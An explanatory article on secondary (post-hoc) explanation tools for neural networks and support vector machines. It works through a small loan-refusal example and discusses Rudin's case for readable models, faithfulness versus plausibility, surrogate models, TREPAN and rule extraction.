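# Explaining models that cannot be read directly: secondary explanation tools for neural networks and support vector machines

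## Why some models need a separate tool to explain them

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to past cases so that it gives outputs for new ones, such as the probability that a patient has a disease or a score that a bank uses to decide whether to grant a loan. With some models, a person can follow how the function gets from input to output. With others, including neural networks and most support vector machines, nobody can follow it, even though every number in the function can be inspected. To explain those models, people use a secondary explanation tool, which is a separate method they apply to the trained model. The literature usually calls the result a post-hoc explanation because the method is applied after training.

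Researchers use "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. According to *GFGE* (2026), some treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, some treat explainability as a precondition of interpretability, and some use the words interchangeably, as Du, Liu and Hu (2018) do in their survey *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*. Distinguishing directly from indirectly interpretable models avoids this disagreement. A person can follow how a directly interpretable model reaches an output from the model's own form, but needs a separate tool to follow an indirectly interpretable one. The tool's explanation is distinct from the model and may not match it.

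### Reading a model directly

Here is a complete model for deciding on loans:

1. If the applicant has missed a payment, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has high debt, refuse.
3. Otherwise, grant the loan.

If an applicant has a missed payment and high debt, rule 1 applies and the reader can stop there, with both the decision and the reason for it. The reader can also see that rule 2 would still refuse the loan without the missed payment. The explanation cannot differ from the model, because the rules are the model. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2019) points out a drawback: each rule in an ordered list like this one depends on all the rules above it, so nobody can read rule 2 on its own. This hardly matters with three rules, but it would with three hundred.

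Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called this property transparency and contrasted it with post-hoc explanation, which may convey something useful about a model without showing how it works. He described three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, which one can prove converges to a unique solution for linear models but not for deep networks. The rule list is simulatable and decomposable, the two levels that matter to someone who wants the reason for an output.

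### What a neural network computes

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, applies a nonlinear function to the sum, and sends the result to the next layer. A common nonlinear function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The nonlinear functions give the network its flexibility, since a stack of weighted sums alone would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

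A network small enough to check by hand, the refusal network, has three inputs, each 0 or 1: x1 for a missed payment, x2 for high debt and x3 for a short credit history. Its score is

s = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + 0.3·x3

and the bank refuses the loan when s is at least 0.5. These are all its outputs:

| Missed payment (x1) | High debt (x2) | Short history (x3) | ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) | Score s | Decision |
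|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | grant |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | grant |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 | refuse |

The ReLU unit outputs 1 only when an applicant has neither a missed payment nor high debt, and this lowers the score by 1. Either problem alone makes the unit output 0, so having both gives the same score as having one. A short credit history (x3) always adds 0.3 to the score, which is otherwise 0 or 1. Adding 0.3 is not enough to raise a score of 0 above the threshold, so x3 changes the score without ever changing the decision.

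The bank refuses applicant (1,1,1), who has every mark against them and a score of 1.3. Removing either the missed payment or the high debt alone leaves the score at 1.3, while removing both lowers it to 0.3. The formula gives the score in each of these cases, but it doesn't determine how much of the refusal is due to the missed payment and how much to the debt.

The network makes the same eight decisions as the three-rule list, but one can see this only because the table is short. Twenty yes-or-no inputs would need more than a million rows, and the table for a network that takes photographs as input would be too large to print. The ReLU unit here also has a meaning that can be put into words ("no missed payment and no high debt") because the example was built that way. Ordinary training does not guarantee this. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that such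 training optimises prediction and does not create a set of meaningful variables, tied to the prediction, from which a person could read off an explanation.

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested how far having a model's numbers helps people follow it. The study gave 1,000 paid online participants three kinds of small model: a decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no tests), a logistic regression (one weighted sum turned into a probability) and a ReLU network. Participants first worked out the output for a given input, using worksheets that led them through the arithmetic. They then predicted the output for a slightly changed input. For the regression and the network, they could see their earlier arithmetic but had no blanks for redoing it. Guessing would have been right half the time on either task. The shares below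 are of the 930 participants who passed an attention check and reported a full attempt.

| Model | Right output | Right output after a change | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People could run the network by hand somewhat better than chance, though a few took more than half an hour. When the input was changed, their 54% accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from guessing, even though the screen showed every weight and intermediate value. Specialists might have done better, and the study used synthetic data with inputs labelled only by letters. But predicting the effect of a changed input is the task that matters to a refused applicant, or to the defence lawyer whom Slack and colleagues imagine arguing over a client's risk score.

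### What a kernel support vector machine computes

A support vector machine reaches its outputs by comparing the new case with old ones. Training keeps some of the past cases, the support vectors, and drops the rest. A function called the kernel measures how similar two cases are. The score of a new case x is a weighted sum of its similarities to the support vectors v1, v2 and so on, plus a constant:

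f(x) = b + a1·K(x, v1) + a2·K(x, v2) + …

The weight a is positive for support vectors from one class and negative for those from the other, and the sign of f(x) gives the decision.

Suppose a bank trains such a machine on three past applicants, described by the same three inputs as before. It granted a loan to (0,0,0) and refused (1,0,0) and (0,1,0). Take the Gaussian kernel, a standard choice, in the version that gives two applicants a similarity of 1 if they are identical and divides it by e (about 2.72) for every input on which they differ. Requiring the machine to classify all three cases correctly, with the widest possible margin, gives

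f(x) = 0.52 + 1.20·K(x, (1,0,0)) + 1.20·K(x, (0,1,0)) − 2.40·K(x, (0,0,0))

with refusal when f(x) is positive. For the applicant (1,1,1) the two refused cases contribute 0.16 each, the granted case takes off 0.12, and with the constant the score comes to about 0.73. The bank refuses. Over all eight possible applicants the decisions are once more those of the rule list and the refusal network.

None of the three training cases had a short credit history, so the bank's data contained nothing about its effect, yet a short history still changes the score. It lowers the score from 1.08 to 0.73 for an applicant with a missed payment and high debt, and raises it from −1.00 to −0.04, just short of refusal, for an applicant with neither problem. This happens because a short history makes an applicant less similar to every stored case, which pulls any score towards the constant 0.52. A person could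 see all four numbers in the formula and not notice this, because the formula attaches its weights to past applicants, while people ask about debts and payments. A real support vector machine may keep hundreds or thousands of support vectors.

A person can read a support vector machine directly if its kernel is linear. A linear kernel multiplies two cases input by input and adds up the products, so the sum over support vectors reduces to one weight per input, however many support vectors there are. The model is then a weighted sum of the inputs, which a person can read as they would a logistic regression.

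### Where the boundary runs

Surveys tend to sort models by type. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), classifies linear and logistic regression, decision trees, rule learners and nearest-neighbour methods as needing no post-hoc analysis, and support vector machines, multi-layer networks and ensembles of many trees as needing it. Silva and colleagues cite a 2007 ranking by Kotsiantis that matches this classification on trees, rules, networks and support vector machines. But it rates nearest-neighbour methods, which classify a new case by a vote among the most similar old ones, as very hard to interpret. This difference is revealing because a kernel support vector machine also weighs similar cases. Whether resemblance to earlier cases counts as a reason seems to depend on how many earlier cases there are and whether the measure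 of similarity means anything to the reader.

Lipton rejected sorting models by type, arguing that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable. A linear model with a vast number of inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A model's weights can also be easy to read but hard to interpret. In his example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. He added that linear models often match deep networks only after someone has heavily engineered their inputs, which makes the inputs themselves hard to understand.

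Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept that readability depends partly on a model's size and audience. They count a single-unit network as simulatable but not a rule base with too many rules, and they allow that even logistic regression may need post-hoc explanation for non-experts. In the hand-calculation experiment, people did clearly better with trees than with networks when both were small. But they also did worse on trees as the number of operations rose, and that number can vary widely between inputs to the same tree. In one tree drawn by Slack and colleagues, one input takes 17 operations and another takes 32. A model's type is therefore a fair first guess at its readability, but its size, inputs and readers can prove that guess wrong. *ML interpretability*, by Räz, also uses a spectrum, with linear models and trees near the readable end and some more general models keeping part of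 their readability. A linear support vector machine with a dozen familiar inputs belongs near the readable end too, but the survey's table doesn't show this because it puts all support vector machines in a single row.

### Explainable, but not understood

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue on philosophical grounds in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks are already explainable, in the same senses as any other phenomenon that scientists study. They consider four accounts of scientific explanation. The deductive-nomological account explains an event by deducing it from laws and particular facts. For the refusal network, the formula and the threshold serve as the laws, the values (1,1,1) are the facts, and the refusal follows. The inductive-statistical account explains an event by showing that it was probable. For example, details of the training procedure and the data explain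 why a network is usually accurate. The causal-mechanical account traces processes and their interactions, which in a network are the signals that pass between units. The new mechanist account lists the parts and activities that together produce the result.

The main example in Erasmus and colleagues' paper is an 18-layer network that grades breast density from mammograms. Its deductive explanation would list every weight in the network and the numbers that encode the image. They argue that this enormous list would still be an explanation, because a deduction remains valid if one replaces a law with a hundred laws that jointly entail it. Its size would make it harder to understand, but understanding depends on the person. They therefore reserve "interpretation" for turning one explanation into another that someone finds easier to understand.

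Philosophers with a more pragmatic view reply that an account is not an explanation if nobody learns anything from it. The dispute makes little difference to a loan applicant, who has no use for a list of weights whether or not it is called an explanation. But the argument does matter in practice, because if a complete derivation of the output always exists, a shorter account can be right or wrong about that derivation.

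### Terms for judging an account

A global explanation covers a model's behaviour over all inputs, while a local explanation covers one output. Erasmus and colleagues treat this distinction as relative, so one explanation is local compared with another if it explains only a subset of what the other explains. Their example is a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number. For positive inputs, it can be described more simply as returning the input unchanged. In the refusal network, the ReLU unit is always 0 for applicants with a missed payment, high debt or both, so their score is exactly 1 + 0.3·x3. This formula is correct for six of the eight possible applicants, including (1,1,1), but it leaves out missed payments and high debt, the two things that lead to a refusal. A local explanation can be completely accurate within its range and still omit what the person wanted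 to know, because the range is too narrow to show it.

Tools also differ in how much access they need. A model-agnostic tool needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. Du and colleagues describe one called permutation importance, which shuffles the values of one input across a set of test cases and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. A model-specific tool uses the model's internal structure, such as the weights of a linear model. On the refusal network, shuffling x3 changes no decision, so permutation importance gives it zero, although its weight is 0.3. Both figures are correct, because permutation importance here reflects x3's effect on the decision, while the weight reflects its effect on the score.

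*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses two terms for the quality of an explanation, as defined by the language-processing researchers Jacovi and Goldberg. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output, and it comes in degrees. An explanation can have either without the other. Lipton warned that tuning explanations to satisfy an audience may produce misleading ones, deliberately or not. He compared them to college admissions decisions in which talk of "leadership" or "originality" hides racial or gender discrimination.

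A bank might tell the applicant (1,1,1), "Your short credit history counted against you," and most people would find that plausible. The statement is true of the refusal network's score but false of its decision. For the support vector machine, it is false even of the score, because a short history lowers this applicant's score for refusal. Yet the two models make the same decision for every possible applicant, so someone who saw only the decisions could not tell which model the statement described. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) concludes more generally that faithfulness is a form of accuracy and can be assessed only against a definite claim about the model.

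Such a claim takes a minute to check when there are only eight rows to look up. Nobody can observe a large network's decision process so directly, so researchers use proxies, each with its own assumptions. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Some are formal tests, which do not always agree. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concludes that people should avoid the problem when the stakes are high by using a model they can read.

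## Deciding whether to explain the model or replace it

Someone who must account for an opaque model's decisions can explain them with a secondary tool or replace the model with one that people can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued for replacing the model wherever decisions deeply affect people's lives, as in medicine, bail and parole.

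Rudin starts with accuracy, since few people would give up an opaque model that made far fewer mistakes. She thinks opaque models often lack this advantage. When the data form a table whose columns mean something to people, such as age or number of past offences, simple and complex models often predict about equally well once someone has prepared the data carefully. The opaque model then has little extra accuracy to justify the trouble of explaining it.

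An explanation that matched everything the model computes would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong about the model somewhere, and its readers may not know where. Rudin argues that if an explanation agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, so people can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

An explanation model can closely match the original model's outputs and still use different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal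 history.

An explanation can also be correct but leave out too much to be useful. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Rudin shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog, and the map for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

Rudin's last two points concern how people use opaque models. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and some may not know it is missing. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, independently, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Adding an explanation model gives people a second model to troubleshoot. A readable model with three rules, using only age and number of past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. Rudin attributes the continued use of proprietary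 models partly to money, since companies would struggle to sell a rule list that anyone can copy.

### Being exactly right about part of a model

An explanation can be useful without reproducing the whole computation, though the dilemma assumes that it must. "A short credit history never changes the decision" is true of the refusal network for all eight possible applicants, yet nobody could reconstruct the network's scores from it. "You would have got the loan with no missed payment and no high debt" is exactly right about applicant (1,1,1). This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, accept that such an explanation can be perfectly faithful to the boundary between a model's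 decisions.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) give a formal version of the dilemma that fails for the same reason. They argue that a complete explanation model makes the tool unnecessary, while an incomplete one needs a third model to explain how it relates to the first, then a fourth, and so on without end. But an incomplete claim only needs to be checked against the original model, which takes eight rows for the claim about short credit histories.

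Explanations are harder to check for a large model, and much of Rudin's worry still applies there. One run of the model shows whether a particular counterfactual is true, but no one can run an image classifier on every possible photograph to confirm that some feature never matters. Surrogates, simpler models fitted to imitate an opaque one, raise a further problem. In Rudin's 90% example, a user can run both models on a given case and discard the explanation if the outputs differ. If the outputs match, the reasons may still differ, as they do between the refusal network and the support vector machine, so more than a tenth of the explanations could be wrong about the model's reasons.

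Rudin suggests calling many of the results of secondary explanation tools "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That wording would have helped with COMPAS, because ProPublica's linear model could describe how scores varied with race without showing that COMPAS used race as an input.

### What a readable model costs in accuracy

Rudin's evidence comes partly from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the models helped her team correct the data and discard false assumptions about it, which improved performance far more than changing the algorithm did. The most accurate models they found were small ones with meaningful inputs. She allows that some high-stakes problem might require a completely opaque model but says she has not met one. Her experience covers healthcare,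 criminal justice, energy and finance, but as a specialist in readable models she may be unusually good at building them.

In *An Empirical Comparison of Interpretable Models to Post-Hoc Explanations*, Mahya and Fürnkranz (2023) trained a random forest, an opaque model that combines many decision trees, and used a tool called GLocalX to build a rule-based surrogate for it. They also ran JRip, a rule-learning program, directly on the data without using the forest. The table gives each rule set's accuracy and its fidelity, the share of cases on which it agrees with the forest.

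| Prediction task | GLocalX accuracy | GLocalX fidelity | JRip accuracy | JRip fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 76.2% | 94.2% | 83.9% | 95.7% |
| German credit risk | 70.0% | 76.4% | 71.2% | 80.9% |
| Mortality (NHANES I) | 78.8% | 81.9% | 82.3% | 83.8% |
| Reoffending within two years | 75.6% | 80.4% | 78.2% | 83.6% |

JRip's predictions matched the forest's more closely than those of the surrogate, GLocalX, on all four tasks, although JRip was trained without the forest. But the comparison was uneven, because JRip was trained on 80% of the data and GLocalX on only 20%. JRip's rules were also longer, and on the income data it produced 28 rules, compared with GLocalX's 10.

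Mahya and Fürnkranz also compared two methods that assign weights to inputs. GA2M, a readable model that adds up the effects of single inputs and pairs of inputs, mostly beat a post-hoc method called MAPLE. Their figures show MAPLE ahead on accuracy for credit card fraud and on fidelity for bank marketing, although they write that GA2M won on every dataset. They reduced each method to one weight per input for the comparison, so the results do not show how well the full GA2M predicts.

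The study does not report the forest's accuracy, so it cannot directly show how much accuracy would be lost by replacing the forest. But the fidelity figures limit the possible loss. If two models disagree on 4.3% of test cases, their accuracies on the full test set can differ by at most 4.3 percentage points. Assuming that both of JRip's income figures come from the same test cases, the forest can be at most 4.3 points more accurate than JRip on those cases. For the other three tasks, the limit is between 16 and 19 points, which is too high to help decide whether to replace the forest.

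A team can measure how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model if it trains a readable and an opaque model on the same cases and compares them on new ones. When there are only two possible outcomes, exactly one model is right wherever they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 50 of 1,000 test cases and the opaque model is right on 28 of those. The opaque model is then 0.6 percentage points more accurate, but a 28-to-22 split could easily arise by chance. A fair comparison also requires equal effort on both models. Rudin objects to comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and attributing the difference to readability.

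### When replacement is not an option

The case for replacement is weaker for photographs and text, because the raw inputs are pixels or pieces of words, and a single pixel means nothing to a reader. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision, but thinks designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. Afroogh and colleagues mention one approach, the concept bottleneck model, in which a network first predicts named concepts and then computes its output from them. A person can read the second step, but the step from pixels to concepts may remain opaque.

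Moshkovitz and colleagues write that no readable design is known for large language models and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. Afroogh and colleagues hope that studying the internal workings of neural networks may someday help researchers build readable networks.

Sometimes ownership prevents people from replacing or inspecting a model. A refused applicant or an outside auditor cannot replace a bank's model, and a hospital that buys a diagnostic system may be unable to inspect it. Rudin counts a proprietary model as a black box even if its formula is simple.

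### Choosing a tool for a purpose

If the opaque model stays in use, the purpose of the explanation determines which claim about the model has to be right. The table lists reasonable starting points. Feature attribution here means a list of numbers that show how much each input contributed to an output.

| Purpose | What the account must get right | Type of tool to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | Which inputs, training cases or internal features lead to bad outputs | Feature attribution, influential training cases or analysis of the network's internal activity |
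| Telling a person how to change an outcome | Whether a change the person can make would change the decision | Counterfactual explanation |
| Auditing | How the model behaves across a stated set of cases | Surrogate or permutation importance, with direct tests on changed inputs |
| Learning about the world | Whether a pattern in the model also exists outside it | Feature attribution or a surrogate to suggest hypotheses, followed by outside evidence |

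The best tool for one purpose can be useless for another. Suppose an attribution method gives applicant (1,1,1) a positive number for short credit history because that input adds 0.3 to her score. A developer studying the score may want to know this, but it would mislead the applicant, who could wait years for a longer history and still be refused. She needs to fix both the missed payment and the debt, so a method that changes one input at a time would find no change that gets her approved. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can also be true but useless if it requires an applicant to change her age or race.

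An auditor needs to separate two questions that ProPublica's analysis treated as one. The auditor can check whether scores differ between racial groups using only the scores and each person's race. Finding out whether the model uses race as an input requires seeing the inputs or testing the model on cases that differ only in race. A surrogate that includes race can help with the first question but cannot settle the second. Legal duties to explain may require another kind of explanation.

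*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) discusses a chest X-ray study by DeGrave and colleagues in which attribution worked well for finding errors. The researchers trained networks to detect a viral infection. The networks did well on held-out images, but saliency maps highlighted image edges and the markers that show which side of the body is which. To test this, the researchers swapped markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so the markers helped the networks predict the source. The networks' performance fell by about half at new hospitals.

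### Why an accurate model and a faithful account do not explain the world

The saliency maps in that study were faithful. They highlighted the side markers just as they highlighted real signs of disease in the lungs, and telling the two apart took knowledge of radiology and of where the images came from. Oh and Jin build a general argument on this point. Scientists often explain a model to learn about what it predicts, such as a disease, and they may assume that an accurate model and a faithful explanation are enough. Oh and Jin call a model reliable when its predictions match real outcomes, while faithfulness concerns only the model. Neither reliability nor faithfulness establishes that the model reaches its outputs in the way the world produces the outcomes.

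More testing does not always help. Suppose that at every hospital where researchers can collect images, sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones. A network that detects posture will then pass the same tests as one that detects disease. To tell the two networks apart, researchers would need a case such as a sick patient lying like a healthy one. More ordinary images will not include such a case, so researchers have to create one, for instance by editing an image, or find a ward that positions every patient the same way. Either approach requires them to know something about the disease or the ward already.

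Oh and Jin argue that the gap would remain even if a model were right about every possible case. In the loan example, suppose that people default exactly when they have a missed payment or high debt. The refusal network and the support vector machine would then both make perfect predictions. A faithful account of the network describes a unit that detects the absence of both problems, while a faithful account of the support vector machine describes similarity to three past applicants. Because both models are equally accurate, their accuracy is no reason to attribute either mechanism to borrowers.

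A scientist might respond by allowing only models that match the phenomenon's known causal structure. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of such a model could describe the real structure at that level of detail, but the scientist would have built that structure in by assumption. At finer levels of detail, the model could still work differently from the world.

Oh and Jin argue that credentials which would be equally good if a belief were false cannot justify the belief. This seems too strict, because most scientific evidence is compatible with some false theory. A weaker version of their conclusion still holds. To treat accuracy as evidence that a model works as the world does, a scientist needs some reason from outside the model and its explanation to expect accurate models of that kind to resemble what they predict. Oh and Jin still think explanations can suggest hypotheses, provided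 that scientists check them against prior theory, independent evidence or experiments.

### How researchers choose and check their tools

Moshkovitz and colleagues think researchers in the field have produced methods faster than they have worked out what the methods are for. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each of 617 papers from three large machine-learning conferences claimed to do. Based on its answers, 77% of the papers proposed new methods, 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability, and 11% included a study with users.

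These percentages are rough. The researchers checked only 25 of the language model's answers and agreed with 88% of them. With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. A 12% error rate would hardly affect the finding that most papers propose new methods, but it is as large as the entire share of papers said to give formal definitions. About half the papers also claimed to be mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, so the figures cover more than secondary tools.

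The same paper reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, and they named 16 different techniques. Eighteen chose a method partly because it was easy to use or well documented, while ten cited rigorous research and testing. Eight either had not evaluated their explanations or had assumed they were correct, five of them because the results matched what they expected. These five were using plausibility as evidence of faithfulness, and an explanation tool that confirms what its user already believes is unlikely to expose a model's mistakes.

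The survey cannot show how common this is. Even if the 34 respondents had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about one in eight to two in five. In fact, 70.6% worked in academia, and, as Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge, people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. Three-quarters said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly, but 44.1% said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality, so some may have been wrong about how much the methods helped.

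### Checking outputs instead of explaining them

Afroogh and colleagues would stop using post-hoc explanations to earn users' trust, partly because some user studies found that explanations make people rely too heavily on wrong outputs. They want qualified experts to test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real results, certify the system and keep records of its performance. Users would then rely on the experts, much as patients take paracetamol on medical advice although researchers do not fully understand how the drug works.

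They consider the objection that experts could check the explanations instead, and reply that an expert who endorses an unfaithful explanation only makes a false account of the model seem more credible. That is a good reason not to accept an explanation just because it sounds right to a radiologist. It does not apply to an explanation that someone has tested against the model, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers.

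Checking outputs also has gaps. The X-ray networks passed their first tests on held-out images. Tests at new hospitals exposed the failure, but the saliency maps and the swaps helped identify the cause. In lending, a bank cannot fully check its decisions because it cannot observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that expert review can be slow, biased or open to capture by powerful interests. They also keep methods such as feature attribution for developers who are debugging models, so they object mainly to explanations for users.

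Some users need more than evidence that a system usually works. Even if experts certified that the bank's model was right 95% of the time, applicant (1,1,1) would not know whether her refusal was a mistake, or what she would have to change to get the loan. A counterfactual can show her a change that would get her the loan, and the bank can check it by running the model once with that change.

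## Imitating the model with a simpler one

An auditor can check a counterfactual for one applicant by running the model once. To learn how the model treats thousands of applicants, the auditor needs a summary of many runs, usually a surrogate. To build one, the auditor runs the opaque model on a set of inputs and fits a small tree or rule list to its outputs instead of to the true outcomes. Like other explanations, surrogates can be global or local, as Burkart and Huber (2020) describe in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*.

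Researchers have been extracting rules from neural networks since 1988. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and counted 81 methods, 78 of them global. Reviews usually sort these methods by how much of the network's interior they use, as Andrews, Diederich and Tickle did in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). A pedagogical method uses only inputs and outputs, so it also works on support vector machines. A decompositional method finds a rule for each unit inside the network and then combines the rules. An eclectic method also examines the units, but its rules link the inputs directly to the output.

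For the refusal network, a decompositional method would first derive a rule for the ReLU unit, which outputs 1 only for applicants with neither a missed payment nor high debt. It would then derive a rule for the score, which reaches 0.5 exactly when that unit outputs 0. Combining the two rules gives "refuse if there is a missed payment or high debt". A pedagogical method could produce the same rule by running the network on all eight inputs, but it would not reveal that the network contains such a unit.

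This works well because the unit takes only two values. Units in real networks usually take a continuous range, and many decompositional methods treat them as simply on or off, which introduces error before they extract any rules. The search also takes a lot of computation, since a unit with 30 yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion combinations of inputs. Later methods such as DeepRED fit a small decision tree to each unit and merge the trees, but El Mekkaoui and colleagues still found most methods suitable mainly for shallow networks. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic took a related approach to language models, building replacement models in which more readable components imitate some of the internal parts.

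### Growing a tree from a network's outputs

TREPAN, a pedagogical method from the 1990s, is still a standard point of comparison. Craven and Shavlik describe it in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* as ordinary tree learning, except that the network can label as many new cases as the tree needs.

1. Run the network on its training cases and replace each true label with the network's output.
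2. Before choosing a test for the top of the tree, make sure there are enough cases, at least 1,000 in their experiments. If the training data has too few, generate more by drawing each input separately, with the frequencies it has in the training data, and run the network on them.
3. Find the single yes-or-no test that best separates the network's classes. Then try adding conditions to make an "m-of-n" test, which a case passes if it meets at least m of n conditions.
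4. Repeat this on each branch, generating only cases that satisfy the tests above it. Work first on the branch where the tree has most to gain, which is the share of cases reaching the branch multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
5. Stop splitting a branch once there is less than a 5% probability that under 95% of its cases belong to one class. Stop the whole tree at a fixed size, here 15 tests.

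Step 2 addresses a weakness of ordinary tree learning. Each split leaves fewer cases for choosing the next one, so splits near the bottom of the tree may be based on only a handful of examples.

Suppose TREPAN runs on the refusal network with all eight inputs equally common. Testing for a missed payment gives one branch in which the network refuses everyone and another in which it refuses half. Testing for high debt does equally well, and testing for a short history does not separate the classes at all. Step 3 then expands the first test to "at least 1 of: missed payment, high debt", which separates refusals from grants perfectly. The finished tree has only this test and matches the network's decisions on all eight inputs.

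Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from data, on four two-class problems. The last column of the table was calculated from their figures, not reported by them.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Network's errors that TREPAN repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | about 90% |
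| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | about 40% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | about 58% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | about 83% |

On the promoter task, the tree has a fidelity of 85.7%, so it disagrees with the network on 14.3% of cases. One of them must be right each time, and the network is 3 percentage points more accurate overall, so the network is right and the tree wrong on about 8.7% of all cases, and the reverse is true on about 5.7%. The network makes errors on 9.4% of cases, so the tree corrects more than half of them. This would be useful if the tree were replacing the network, but it makes the tree a poor explanation, because someone reading it to find out where the network goes wrong would miss most of the network's mistakes.

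TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoter task. In Mahya and Fürnkranz's study, by contrast, rules learned directly from data beat rules extracted from a forest. The number of cases available to learn from may explain much of this difference. TREPAN could have the network label unlimited new cases, while the surrogate in the later study had only a fifth of the data. If a bank can extract a tree that predicts nearly as well as its network, it has good reason to use the tree instead, as Rudin would recommend.

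TREPAN's trees were also small. Its tree for protein-coding DNA had 10 tests, compared with 155 in C4.5's. TREPAN's tests are more complicated, but they contained only 36 conditions in total. Craven and Shavlik used size as a proxy for comprehensibility and did not test the trees on readers.

### Extracting rules from support vector machines

The simplest way to extract rules from a support vector machine is to relabel its training cases with its own decisions and run C4.5 on them. Martens and co-authors describe this method in a book chapter on rule extraction, along with a variant that uses only the support vectors. They also suggest generating extra cases for the machine to label, as TREPAN does.

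Relabelling cases with the model's decisions discards its scores. In the loan example, the refusal network and the support vector machine make the same decisions on all eight cases, so relabelling produces the same tree for both. The tree describes those decisions correctly but not how each model reaches them, and it omits short credit history, which affects both models' scores. Some methods preserve more of this information by fitting the surrogate to the model's probabilities instead. A tree fitted to the refusal network's scores would need to test for a short history.

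Núñez, Angulo and Català (2002), in *Rule extraction from support vector machines*, used the support vectors to draw regions. Their method groups the cases in each class and finds a typical point, or prototype, for each group. It centres an ellipsoid on the prototype and uses the group's support vector farthest from it to set the first axis. If the prototype or an end of an axis falls in the other class, or the ellipsoid contains one of the other class's support vectors, the method divides the group and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. Each finished ellipsoid becomes a rule. A version with axis-parallel boxes gives rules that are easier to read, such as "petal length between 2.89 and 5.17".

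On 12 artificial datasets, the rules' error rates were within 4 percentage points of the support vector machine's. Similar accuracy is only weak evidence of fidelity. On one dataset, the machine was wrong on 16% of test cases and the ellipsoid rules on 15%, so they could have disagreed on anywhere from 1% to 31% of cases, depending on how many mistakes they shared.

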